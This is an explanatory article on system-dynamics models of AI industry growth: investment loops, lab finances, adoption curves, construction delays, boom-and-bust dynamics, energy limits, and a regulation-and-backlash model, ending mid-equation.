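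Suppose outsiders withdraw after five years and m falls from 2 to 0.5. The firm can still replace whatever wears out, so its capital stays at $1,049 billion and its customers may notice nothing. But its investment falls from $524 billion in the fifth year to $210 billion in the sixth, so the companies that make chips and build data centres lose 60% of their sales to the firm in one year.

So far m has been fixed, but investors consider growth when they decide how much to put in. Suppose m is 2 while revenue grows at 60%, and investors lower m by 0.3 for every ten percentage points that growth falls below 60%. If growth slips to 50% for one year, m drops to 1.7 and growth falls to 48% the next year, then 46%, then 43%, and stops about ten years after the slip. If investors lower m by only 0.2 for the same shortfall, growth recovers from 50% to 52%, then 54%. The two cases differ only in how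 strongly investors react to slower growth, and modellers have little evidence to choose between them. Cunningham and colleagues, who note that AI laboratories depend mostly on outside investment, ask for better estimates of how financing costs respond to changes in capability.

OpenAI may soon provide some. Forlini cites reports that it expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned, and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round while its revenue stands still. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company made an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. But a source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at $45 billion a year if the company could spend all of it. A model should therefore include cash as a stock,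 since a firm with large reserves can keep buying computing power long after investors lose interest.

Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs from revenue. According to Huxiu, it spent $10.56 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in 2023, $1.60 in 2025 and $0.48 in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz calculates that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. In the third quarter it returned to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on computing power bought at short notice, at a much higher price than under its long-term contracts.

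Yet Anthropic raised much more. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic planned to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56–63 billion for the company before expenses. Existing owners planned to sell another 24 million shares and keep the proceeds, so a modeller should not count those proceeds as finance for chips. Landymore puts the final amount raised at $81 billion.

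The reason to raise so much is the company's contractual spending commitments, which Nolan puts at about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. If Anthropic spread them evenly over ten years, it would spend about $90 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion at an annual rate. In terms of the model, Anthropic has already fixed its future investment, and m will depend on whether revenue catches up. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

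Some of the outside money comes from the companies that sell the chips. A supplier lends to a customer, the customer buys chips, and the supplier's profits let it lend more. This loop raises m even if AI use doesn't grow. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, finance experts disagree about the danger. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks such feedback makes the system more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke replies that Nvidia's lending is small relative to its cash flow, unlike that of the telecoms suppliers Lucent and Nortel in 1999. Jonathan Parker of MIT sees an advantage in suppliers' lending because it keeps losses away from banks and pension funds. His point concerns the rest of the economy, and a model of the AI industry would still show the supplier losing money and customers at the same time.

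### Setting the example against real figures

The numbers for v and m above were chosen for easy arithmetic. Replacing them with real ones requires checking what each published figure includes.

Annualized revenue is the revenue from a short period, such as a month, scaled up to a full year. If a company is growing, this figure overstates what it earned over the past year, and OpenAI's version also includes projected customer usage. Companies also count sales through partners differently. In an example from Mills (2026), *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue of $50 billion would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method.

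The table takes the total 2025 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from Tom's Hardware, and their 2026 spending plans from Fortune's October 2026 reporting.

| Figure | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies, 2025 | about $410 billion | Everything, including Amazon's warehouses |
| Their plans for 2026 | up to about $740 billion | The same; upper end where a company gave a range |
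| Goldman Sachs projection for 2026, from Chicago Booth Review | over $1 trillion | AI only, but all companies worldwide |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, from Mills | about $50 billion, or $70 billion | Only its share of certain partner sales, or the full price |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026, from Nolan | $17 billion, or $68 billion a year | Full price of sales through cloud partners |

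Using the full-price figures, the two laboratories earn about $138 billion a year. The four companies plan to spend 5.4 times that in 2026, so m is 5.4. Everything the four companies buy in 2025 and 2026, $1,150 billion in total, is a rough stand-in for K. This makes v 0.12, less than a third of the value in the example. If a fifth of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is 44% and the loop gain is 3.2. If m were 1, meaning that every dollar of the laboratories' revenue was reinvested, the gain would be only 0.6 and the capital would shrink.

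This calculation leaves out AI revenue that the cloud companies earn from other customers. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft don't report it using a common definition, and adding their figures would count some money twice. According to Huxiu, Anthropic alone has agreed to buy about $115 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $45 billion from Microsoft. These payments will be AI revenue for the cloud companies, but Anthropic has to fund them with money from its customers or investors. For v to reach the example's 0.4, final customers would have to pay about $460 billion a year in total.

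Some of the return on AI also never appears as AI revenue. Meta, for instance, may use AI to sell more advertising. All four companies can pay for data centres with money from their older businesses, which counts as outside finance in this model even though it comes from within the company. They can therefore keep m far above 1 for longer than a start-up could, if their shareholders allow it.

A more serious problem is that revenue cancels out of the growth rate. Investment per dollar of revenue (m) times revenue per dollar of capital (v) is investment per dollar of capital. If the true revenue were twice as high, m would be half as large and v twice as large, and the growth rate would still be 44%. A modeller who takes both numbers from the same year will therefore reproduce that year's growth even if revenue had no influence on investment. To test for that influence, a modeller has to check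 whether investment followed unexpected changes in revenue.

### How adoption spreads

The one-stock model also holds v constant, so ten times as much capital always earns ten times as much revenue. This can continue only while there are new customers, or while existing customers keep spending more. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard model of how new customers arrive in 1969. It divides a market of fixed size N into people who have adopted a product and people who haven't yet:

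new adopters per year = (p + q × adopters ÷ N) × (N − adopters)

The number p is the strength of outside influence, such as advertising and news, and q is the strength of word of mouth. Suppose 1,000 firms might adopt an AI tool, with p at 0.03 and q at 0.4 (again, invented values). In the first year there are no users to recommend the tool, and 3% of the firms, or 30, adopt it because of outside influence. In the second year those 30 users add a little word of mouth, and 41 more firms adopt it. Another 54 adopt it in the third year. New adoptions peak at about 116 firms a year after roughly six years, when about 46% of the firms have the tool. They then decline because fewer firms are left to persuade.

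Word of mouth creates a reinforcing loop, and the shrinking pool of non-adopters creates a balancing loop. Adoption needs outside influence to start from zero. If there were no word of mouth, adoption would be fastest in the first year and slow from then on. The model has no outflow for adopters who stop using the product, so someone modelling AI subscriptions should add one for cancellations.

Roman and Bertolotti mention one study that applied the Bass model to AI patents and another that fitted an epidemic model to the spread of AI among more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They object to the standard approach because it treats each technology as spreading in isolation. In the growth loop, capability would have to affect adoption too. A more capable AI model could lead people to recommend AI more often, which raises q, or make it useful to people who had no use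 for it before, which raises N. The two changes look alike at first, but only raising N increases the level at which adoption stops.

### Having AI and using it heavily

Adoption surveys often count anyone who uses AI at all. According to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, a quarter of US businesses use AI, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's survey of employees in the third quarter of 2026 found that 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day. The Census and Gallup figures are compatible because a survey of businesses counts a company with 10,000 employees once, the same as a bakery with three, and because some employees use AI that their employer never bought.

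Daily users matter most to the growth loop. Suppose that each brings in ten times as much revenue as a less frequent user, an invented ratio. Of every 100 employees, 16 use AI daily and 37 less often, so the daily users bring in 81% of the revenue. If ten more employees start using AI occasionally, revenue rises by 5%. If ten occasional users become daily users, it rises by 46%. The simplest way to model this is to have separate stocks for occasional and daily users, with one flow for people who start using AI and another for occasional users who become daily users.

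Anthropic's accounts suggest that the second flow can be very strong. About 83% of its revenue in 2025 came from customers who pay according to how much they use, and Huxiu reports a net revenue retention of roughly 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Most of Anthropic's growth could therefore have happened without new customers. The flow can also weaken quickly. People at OpenAI blame its flat revenue on customers who haven't increased their spending, according to the report that Landymore cites.

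### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

With p set to zero, the Bass model gives logistic growth, an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at half of its final level. Modellers often fit this curve to early data to estimate the final level, but ChatGPT's growth shows that such estimates can be unreliable. OpenAI announced 0.8 billion weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, 51 weeks later.

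On a logistic curve, the ratio of users to potential users who haven't yet adopted grows by the same factor every year. If the ceiling is 2 billion users, this ratio rose from 0.8 ÷ 1.2 to 1.2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.25-fold, in the 51 weeks. If the ceiling is 5 billion, it rose about 1.66-fold. Both curves pass through the two announced numbers. A year later they are fairly close, at 1.55 and 1.73 billion users, but after two years they reach about 1.8 billion and 2.35 billion. By then, the first curve has almost levelled off, while the second is near its fastest growth.

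OpenAI had reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, which neither curve fits. Extended back to that date, they give 240 million and 330 million. A logistic curve through all three points has a ceiling of about 1.4 billion. A Gompertz curve, another common S-shape that slows down earlier and more gradually, also passes through all three but has a ceiling of about 1.9 billion. The data aren't enough to show which is right, and a modeller who tries only one will be far too confident about the result.

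The ceiling can also rise. In Roman and Bertolotti's model, each technology grows logistically towards its own market capacity, which rises as long as related technologies combined are larger than the technology. Growth can then flatten for years and resume when a related technology starts growing quickly. Forecasters who fitted a fixed ceiling during the pause would have been badly wrong, even though their curve matched all the data they had.

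Revenue is even harder to extrapolate than users, because people can always spend more. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. A logistic curve through these numbers levels off just below $20 billion a quarter, or about $80 billion a year. At that level, the company would find it very hard to pay for its commitments. Williams considers it possible that demand for Anthropic's products is close to saturation. Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter, and attributes the slowdown to stronger competition, complaints about some of Anthropic's models and perhaps seasonal effects. If he is right, the slowdown was temporary and the curve levels off too low.

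## Adding delays and resource limits

The one-stock model leaves out building time and shortages of electricity, chips or money. Delays and shortages slow growth and can turn steady growth into boom and bust.

### A construction pipeline

To represent building time, a modeller adds a second stock, the value of data centres under construction (P). Investment flows into P, and finished projects flow out of P into working capital (K). If construction takes 1.5 years on average, the equations are:

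change in P per year = m × v × K − P ÷ 1.5

change in K per year = P ÷ 1.5 − d × K

With the earlier values (v = 0.4, m = 2, d = 0.2), investment is 0.8 × K. Once growth has settled down, both stocks grow at the same rate, g, so the change in P is g × P and the change in K is g × K. Putting these into the two equations and combining them gives:

(g + 1/1.5) × (g + 0.2) = 0.8 ÷ 1.5

The positive solution is g = 0.33, compared with 0.60 when construction takes no time. These are continuous rates, so capital grows by 40% in a year instead of 82%. A firm that starts with $100 billion of working capital and $80 billion under construction has $529 billion of working capital after five years, whereas it would have $2,009 billion without the delay.

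The table shows the effect of other building times.

| Average construction time (years) | Growth rate (g) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 3.5 |

The loop gain is still 4 in every row, because building time affects when new capital arrives but not how much arrives. A longer delay therefore slows growth without stopping it, and the firm still breaks even at m = 0.5. The delay also limits how much more money can speed up growth. Doubling m to 4 raises the growth rate from 0.60 to 1.40 if construction takes no time, but only from 0.33 to 0.63 with the pipeline.

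Dividing P by 1.5 spreads completion dates widely, so a few projects finish almost immediately and others take many years. If every project took exactly 1.5 years, growth would be 0.31, so the average matters much more here than the spread. Little's law gives the average construction time as the work under construction divided by the work completed each year, but this assumes a steady flow. When every project takes exactly 1.5 years, the calculation gives 1.9 years, because the newest and largest batches are all unfinished.

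The pipeline also affects the estimate of v from real data. In the example, 44% of the capital that the firm has paid for and that has not yet worn out is still under construction. If the same were true of the $1,150 billion used as a proxy for K in the earlier estimate, finished data centres would earn 22 cents per dollar a year instead of 12.

### After the orders stop

Suppose the firm with $100 billion of working capital and $80 billion under construction loses confidence and stops ordering. At first, finished projects add $53 billion of working capital a year, while only $20 billion a year wears out. Working capital therefore keeps growing for 15 months, to $117 billion, and doesn't fall below $100 billion until more than three years after the last order.

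If customers have also started to leave, all of this growth adds to the excess. The firm could cancel some projects, which a modeller can represent with a second outflow from P. But it may have signed contracts for the chips, and a half-finished data centre earns nothing, so finishing it can be cheaper even in a slump. New orders therefore fall before openings do, which makes statistics on newly opened data centres a poor guide to whether a boom is continuing.

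### Building too little

The firm in the pipeline example invests a fixed multiple of its revenue, but real managers respond to what they can see. Forrester's *Market Growth as Influenced by Capital Investment* (1968) gives an example of how a rule that seems sensible to each department can hold back the whole firm. According to O'Reilly's *A Conceptual Model of Market Growth and Capital Investment*, Forrester's model grew out of his experience advising young technology companies around Boston.

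The firm in the model has an unlimited market. Salespeople bring in orders, and a fixed share of the revenue pays for more salespeople, which makes a reinforcing loop. Customers order less if deliveries are slow. The managers in charge of production also watch delivery times, and they don't forecast demand at all:

capacity ordered per month = capacity × expansion fraction

The expansion fraction is zero when deliveries take as long as the managers' target, and it rises as they fall behind.

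Morecroft (1981), in *System Dynamics*, tests these rules separately and then together. With no limit on production, sales grow exponentially throughout the 80-month simulation. When he instead sets orders from outside the model and raises them by 50% in month 10, the factory catches up by month 24. But with all the rules in place, growth falters from month 18, and then capacity and the sales force shrink. Slow deliveries deter customers, which reduces the revenue that pays for salespeople.

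Morecroft chose an extreme case for this last simulation. The managers want strong evidence before they expand, and their delivery target drifts towards the firm's recent delivery times, so they gradually come to see long waits as normal. With bolder managers and a fixed target, the firm could have kept growing.

An AI company short of computing power similarly makes its customers wait, through slow answers and limits on use. If it buys more computing power only after many of them complain, it may lose customers who would have paid for the extra capacity. Its sales figures would then look like evidence of weak demand, and a modeller who fitted a demand curve to them would underestimate the maximum demand.

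### Building too much

Managers can try to avoid this by forecasting demand and building ahead of it. In *Getting Big Too Fast*, Sterman, Henderson and colleagues (2007) simulate two competing firms that do so. Each firm's costs fall by 30% whenever its cumulative production doubles, which gives both a reason to grow faster than the other. An aggressive firm cuts its prices and builds enough capacity for at least 80% of the market. A conservative firm aims for half, and settles for less if it expects excess capacity.

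Capacity takes a year on average to adjust, so the firms need a forecast. They assume that recent growth will continue:

expected demand = latest reported demand × e^(recent growth rate × capacity delay)

This rule is exact while the growth rate is constant but produces large errors when the rate changes. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then $17 billion in 2026. Extrapolating the first rise gives $430 billion for the second quarter of 2027. Applied three months later, the same rule gives only $78 billion for the third quarter of 2027. Measuring growth over a longer period makes the forecast steadier but slower to reflect a change.

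The customers in the simulation follow the Bass model, with replacement purchases added. Sales rise, peak when most potential customers have bought the product, and then fall to the level of replacement purchases. If capacity could adjust instantly, a firm would always earn more by being aggressive. A firm facing a conservative rival would gain $1.3 billion by switching to the aggressive strategy in a slow market and $1.8 billion in a fast one. But if both firms switched, both would earn less than if neither had.

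With the one-year delay, the advantage reverses in fast markets, where word-of-mouth strength (q in the Bass formula) is above about 1.3. Sterman and colleagues set q at 2 in their fast market, and sales peak shortly before the sixth year. Both firms are short of capacity for the first year and a half, so they expand. When sales fall, the aggressive firm is soon using less than half of its capacity. It gets the cost advantage it wanted, ending the simulation with unit costs 57% below its rival's, but the unused capacity cost more than that advantage was worth.

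Surprisingly, the aggressive strategy works in a wider range of markets if costs fall less with experience. This is because when costs fall quickly, prices do too, which brings customers in sooner and makes the later fall in sales steeper.

The paper's real example is JDS Uniphase, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks. It expanded aggressively in the late 1990s, then cut more than 23,000 jobs, 81% of its workforce, and lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) had people manage a new product in a simulated market, and many of them also built too much capacity. People can therefore make this mistake even when their decisions aren't programmed to follow the forecasting rule.

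Two of the model's assumptions make it too pessimistic for AI. Its firms cannot use old capacity for new products, whereas an AI company can run its next model on the chips it already has. The number of potential customers also grows only when prices fall. Three other assumptions make the model too optimistic. The firms never go bankrupt, they learn of each other's building plans after only a short delay, and their capacity adjusts faster than most estimates for real industries. Sterman and colleagues find that more realistic assumptions on these points make the aggressive strategy fail in slower markets too.

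### Boom and bust in three equations

Roman and Bertolotti leave out individual firms and forecasts. Their model of boom and bust describes the market for a technology with three stocks:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ u) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

The term α × supply × demand represents sales. Sales use up demand, which then regrows towards the market capacity, u. Sales also attract investment, which raises supply. The values in the table, except for u and the starting values, are rates per unit of time. That unit is undefined and could be a week or a year.

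| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Supply created per unit of investment | 0.025 |
| d | Share of supply lost | 0.05 |
| r | Growth rate of demand | 0.01 |
| α | Rate at which supply meets demand and sales attract investment | 0.005 |
| c | Share of investment lost | 0.05 |
| σ | Diffusion between technologies (networked version only) | 0.01 |
| u | Market capacity at the start | 100 |
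| | Supply and investment at the start | 1 each |
| | Demand at the start | 0 to 10 |

The model behaves in three ways, depending on α. Below a threshold of c × d ÷ (b × u), which is 0.001 with these values, supply falls to zero and demand stays at its maximum. At the threshold, the loop from supply to sales to investment and back to supply has a gain of one in an untouched market. Above the threshold, investment sustains supply, and the market settles at a steady level. When α is 0.005, for example, supply settles at 1.6, demand at 20 and investment at 3.2.

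Above a second threshold, the market never settles. Supply grows until it has used up most of the demand, sales and investment fall, supply decays, and demand recovers enough to start another boom. The formula for this threshold is:

α = [c² + 3cd + d² + √(c⁴ + 6c³d + 11c²d² + 6cd³ + d⁴ + 4cdr(c + d))] ÷ (2bu)

Roman and Bertolotti give the result as 0.005, but the exact figure is 0.00508. The value of α in the table is therefore just inside the stable range, so running the model with it produces very slowly fading swings instead of lasting cycles.

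Roman and Bertolotti use α for both the rate at which sales attract investment and the rate at which sales use up demand, assuming for simplicity that the two are equal. If the rates can differ, the thresholds depend only on how strongly sales attract investment. The rate at which sales use up demand affects how large the supply becomes, but not whether the market cycles. This supports the paper's conclusion that excess investment causes the instability.

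### Booms that spread between technologies

In the networked version, each technology has its own supply, demand, investment and market capacity. There are ten technologies, each linked to five others on average, and demand for one enlarges the markets for its neighbours:

change in market capacity = σ × (combined demand for linked technologies − own demand), or zero if this is negative

With α at 0.001 and σ at 0.001, demand overshoots once and then settles. Raising σ to 0.005 produces irregular booms and busts, with later booms generally larger than earlier ones. The formulas for a single technology help to explain why, because both thresholds are inversely proportional to market capacity. If the market grows to about five times its original size, an α of 0.001 is enough to cause cycles, even though investors respond to sales exactly as before.

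The irregular pattern is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Roman and Bertolotti ran the model twice with starting demand that differed by 0.01, and estimated that the gap grew about 2.7-fold every 1,000 time units. The chaos is temporary, and demand eventually collapses to zero. This last result needs checking, because in the printed equations demand can come extremely close to zero but never reach it, and it starts growing again once supply has decayed. The collapse may reflect the length of the simulation or the limits of computer arithmetic.

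Roman and Bertolotti call their parameter values illustrative and don't claim to have calibrated them to a real market. With these values, a cycle just above the threshold lasts about 450 time units. Supply lasts 20 units on average, so if it represents chips that last five years, one unit is three months and a cycle takes about 112 years. Demand would also grow by at most 4% a year. Anyone applying the model to AI has to choose new values, which will change the thresholds.

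Roman and Bertolotti's main comparison with real booms and busts uses 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership, between 2017 and 2021. The number of trades rises and crashes irregularly, much as demand does in the simulation. But they compared the two only visually, and didn't fit the model to the data or test whether another explanation fits better. Many people bought NFTs hoping to resell them at a higher price, but the equations don't include prices or resale.

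The demand equation assumes that a purchase satisfies the customer for a while, as with a games console. This fits AI less well because a company that pays for AI this month usually needs it again next month. The treatment of supply suits AI better. It assumes that sales don't reduce supply, and a chip that has processed one request can process the next.

Roman and Bertolotti recommend slower investment and more diffusion of knowledge between technologies, but in their networked model more diffusion can itself cause chaos. They argue that open standards would make the market more stable by spreading links more evenly. Policymakers would need to know whether this benefit outweighs the destabilising effect of stronger links, which the paper doesn't measure.

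### Electricity, chips and money

None of these models includes material shortages. To add shortages of electricity, chips and finance, a modeller needs a separate balancing loop for each, because their supply responds at different speeds. A data centre takes roughly one to three years to build, a chip or memory plant takes about three to five, and a high-voltage power line often takes longer.

The table uses round numbers from these ranges. It shows how much of the demand suppliers can meet when they finish building new capacity, if they planned just enough to match demand when they started.

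| Input | Assumed construction time | Demand growing at 0.33 a year | Demand growing at 0.15 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings | 1.5 years | 61% met | 80% met |
| Chip packaging and memory plants | 3 years | 37% met | 64% met |
| Power lines and substations | 6 years | 14% met | 41% met |

Suppliers can close the gap by building to meet forecast demand instead, but then they risk a glut, as the firms in *Getting Big Too Fast* did.

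The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This is growth of about 16% a year. The agency lists grid connection delays among the main limits, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit).

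Grid operators often make new customers wait in a queue instead of charging them more. In a model, a full grid should therefore lengthen the construction time. If the average construction time rises from 1.5 to 3 years, growth in the pipeline example falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Local opposition can add further delay. Developers can avoid the queue by installing their own generators, which is faster but costs more.

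Chip shortages act mainly through prices. If scarce chips make each data centre 50% more expensive, the same investment buys a third less capacity, and growth in the pipeline example falls from 0.33 to 0.21. Owners of existing chips can charge more for them while the shortage lasts, which partly offsets this effect. High prices also encourage manufacturers to build plants, but the extra supply arrives only years later, when demand may have changed.

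A shortage can also make demand look larger than it is. Suppose customers need 100 chips and the manufacturer can make only 80, so it fills 80% of every order. Customers respond by ordering 125 to get the 100 they need. The manufacturer now fills only 64%, so they order 156, and then 195. If the manufacturer builds capacity for 195, it will have far too much once customers can get the 100 they need and cancel the rest. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, models this process and finds that manufacturers who can expand quickly suffer smaller bubbles. A model therefore needs separate variables for real needs and orders.

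The cost of capital can change within days, but its effect depends on how long an asset lasts. To repay $100 over five years, the typical life of an AI chip, a firm needs $23.10 a year at 5% interest and $26.40 at 10%, only 14% more. Over 30 years, a plausible life for a power station, the annual payment rises from $6.50 to $10.60, or 63%. Higher interest rates could therefore discourage firms from building power supplies while they keep buying chips, which would make the electricity shortage worse a few years later. If lenders refused to lend at any interest rate, investment in both chips and power supplies would stop.

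### When efficiency increases total use

If scarce electricity leads engineers to design more efficient AI, the electricity savings may be smaller than expected. MIT's Sloan School of Management explains that efficiency makes AI cheaper, which increases its use. Economists call this a direct rebound effect.

Suppose that a better algorithm halves both the electricity and the total cost of each answer. If a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.5%, use rises by 41% and total electricity falls by 29%. If a 1% price cut raises use by about 1.5%, use grows to 2.8 times its original level and total electricity rises by 41%. Total electricity stays the same if a 1% price cut raises use by 1%.

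A chip that halves only the electricity used per answer is much less likely to have this effect. If electricity makes up a fifth of the cost, an answer becomes 10% cheaper. Even with the stronger response, use rises by only 17%, and total electricity falls by 41%. Modellers therefore have to account for an improvement's effect on price as well as on energy use.

In a demonstration with the En-ROADS climate simulator, John Sterman of MIT Sloan found that faster efficiency gains in AI would hardly reduce global warming by 2100 without new climate policies. This result is weak evidence of a large rebound, because data centres use a small part of the world's energy, and even eliminating that use would have a limited effect on the climate.

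Rebounds can also occur outside the AI industry, and a simulation of data centres alone would not include them. Sterman and Turliuk (2026), in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, examine AI that makes energy systems and other sectors more efficient. People may use more of whatever has become cheaper, or spend the savings on something else that uses energy. Sterman and Turliuk expect these effects to reduce or even reverse the emissions reductions unless governments adopt climate policies. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025) argues that AI's effects on markets and social norms matter too, and that studying them requires both qualitative and quantitative research.

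### Limits to growth as a pattern

*The Limits to Growth* also gave its name to a common pattern in system dynamics, in which a reinforcing loop drives growth until a limited resource strengthens a balancing loop. In *Limits to AI Growth*, Bhardwaj, Alexander and Becker (2025) apply this pattern to AI and identify six barriers: diminishing returns to larger models, a lack of new training data, weak returns on investment, energy shortages, pressure to account for environmental damage, and organised resistance. They argue that companies' responses to these barriers allow growth to continue only for a time, while other people bear the social and environmental harm.

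The paper draws causal loop diagrams but doesn't simulate them, so it cannot show which barrier comes first or how much that barrier slows growth. Some of its evidence is also out of date. Bhardwaj and colleagues support the barrier of weak returns by citing genuine AI adoption of 5% among US businesses, whereas the Census Bureau's latest figure is a quarter. The surveys may define use differently, but adoption has clearly grown.

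Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite an estimate that raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased its success rate at writing programs from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion-dollar budget would raise it to just over 91%. The estimate changes only the budget and leaves out better algorithms, which could raise the rate above 91%.

If a limit is fixed and acts without delay, growth follows an S-shaped curve without overshooting. Growth overshoots if the response comes late, as with the power lines in the table, or if growth damages the resource it depends on. For each barrier, a modeller therefore needs to know how quickly companies notice it, how long they take to respond, and whether the resource recovers when growth slows.

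Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long the world's energy resources could support exponential growth, using the growth rate of demand as an input. If all energy demand grew by 15% a year, their formula gives about 150 years until humanity has used up all the deuterium in the oceans, a fuel for nuclear fusion. At 3%, it would take about 680 years. Even an enormous stock doesn't last long under exponential growth. The calculation is of little use for predicting AI's actual path, because in the model scarce energy never raises prices or reduces demand.

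Nachtrieb and Smith also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They put AI's share at 1.5% in 2024 and its recent growth at 15% a year. With these figures, the date is about right only if all other use stops growing. If other use keeps growing at 2.9% a year, the rate they cite for electricity, AI's use would match it in about 2059.

Guliyeva and colleagues added data centres as a source of pollution to an updated version of the *Limits to Growth* model. The added pollution changed the model's other variables in the expected direction. Because they chose variables that raise pollution, their exercise tests whether the old model can accommodate data centres, not whether AI will cause a collapse.

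### The build-out in 2026

The building boom of 2026 depends on large advance orders. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI, so a modeller cannot put all of it into the construction pipeline. Even so, these companies will find it hard to stop quickly if demand falls.

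The same report finds that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investments than their businesses bring in. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, so this is not a sign that they are about to run out of money, but it makes their building plans more sensitive to the views of lenders and shareholders than when they could pay for everything themselves.

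Planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA does not expect developers to build them all. Developers may also apply for connections in several places and build in only one, much as chip buyers order more than they need. A full queue for grid connections is therefore weak evidence of future demand. It does suggest that the grid will prevent some overbuilding, since developers have less reason to finish a data centre they cannot power.

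Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, argues that the data-centre boom is a bubble that will be expensive for society when it bursts. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 and Anthropic's spending commitments, which are many times its annual revenue, support this view. The best evidence against it is that computing power is still scarce. Anthropic had to pay much higher prices for the computing it bought at short notice, and the IEA reports shortages of memory and chip packaging. Companies would be unlikely to pay such prices if they had many idle chips.

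However, a shortage now doesn't rule out a glut later. In Sterman and colleagues' fast market, both firms are short of capacity before they have too much, and the shortage is part of the reason they expand. To judge whether companies are overbuilding, an analyst has to compare the capacity under construction with expected demand when it opens. Rental prices for older chips would give an earlier warning than new data-centre openings, because customers who need less computing power can stop renting long before developers finish the centres they have started building.

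If a glut did occur, it might clear faster than the glut in fibre-optic cable after 2000, since chips don't last as long as cables. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, an industry with 50% too many chips would have the right number after buying none for about two years. Those two years would be disastrous for chipmakers. A surplus of buildings and power lines would take much longer to clear.

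## Modelling regulation and public backlash

Electricity and chips can run short whether or not anyone objects to AI. Regulation needs people who want it, and they have to get a government to act. The AI Safety Camp model follows this process from the first visible harm to the final rule. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, describe it mainly for activists and policymakers, who can change its assumptions in an online simulation tool called Insight Maker. (The first two names are usernames on the forum LessWrong.)

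### Layers, loops and scales

The model has three layers. The reality layer contains AI technology and its market. The perception layer contains the harm that AI already does and the harm it may do later. The response layer contains public concern, activism and industry influence, which together shape domestic and international rules. Those rules slow AI's growth in the reality layer.

Four core loops run through the layers. Capability speeds up its own growth, because better AI gives researchers better tools and attracts investment. Safety research works against this. Better AI helps researchers study how to control AI, but it also makes the systems more powerful, so control can fall behind even while it improves.

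In the regulation loop, more capable AI harms people now and raises future risk because it is harder to control. Both the harm and the risk add to public grievance, which leads to new rules. In the last loop, activists speed up this process and companies that profit from growth obstruct it.

Every variable in the model is on a scale from zero to one, and a capability of 1 means full AGI. With this scale, the team doesn't need to invent a unit for grievance, but the model is hard to compare with data. One modeller might take a grievance of 0.6 to mean that 60% of adults want slower AI development. Another could use the share of adults who expect AI to do more harm than good, and would get a different number from the same population.

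### From an incident to a rule

An incident has to pass through four steps before it affects regulation. People hear about it, some become angry, some of those put pressure on politicians, and politicians turn part of that pressure into rules. WillPetillo and colleagues stress that every step loses some of the signal and adds a delay.

The losses multiply, so if half of the signal gets through each of four steps (a hypothetical figure), a sixteenth of it reaches the regulations. The delays add up, so four steps of six months each take two years.

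One strong step can make up for several weak ones. If one of the four steps doubles the signal instead of halving it, a quarter of it gets through instead of a sixteenth. The public may react to an incident more strongly than the damage alone would justify, perhaps because people see it as a warning of worse to come. Politicians may also do more than voters ask.

Experts can also raise the alarm before the public notices any harm. According to WillPetillo and colleagues, this is less likely when researchers come to believe that nothing can be done, or when the law doesn't protect whistleblowers. The team considers transparency and a fast response to incidents among the most powerful influences in the model, but infers this from the model's structure, not from systematic tests.

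### A capacity and its limiter

The team also built a much smaller model of a capacity that feeds on itself and a limiter that tries to catch up. It describes the results in words and graphs. The simplest equations that behave in the same way are:

change in C per year = a × (C − L)

change in L per year = k × (C − L)

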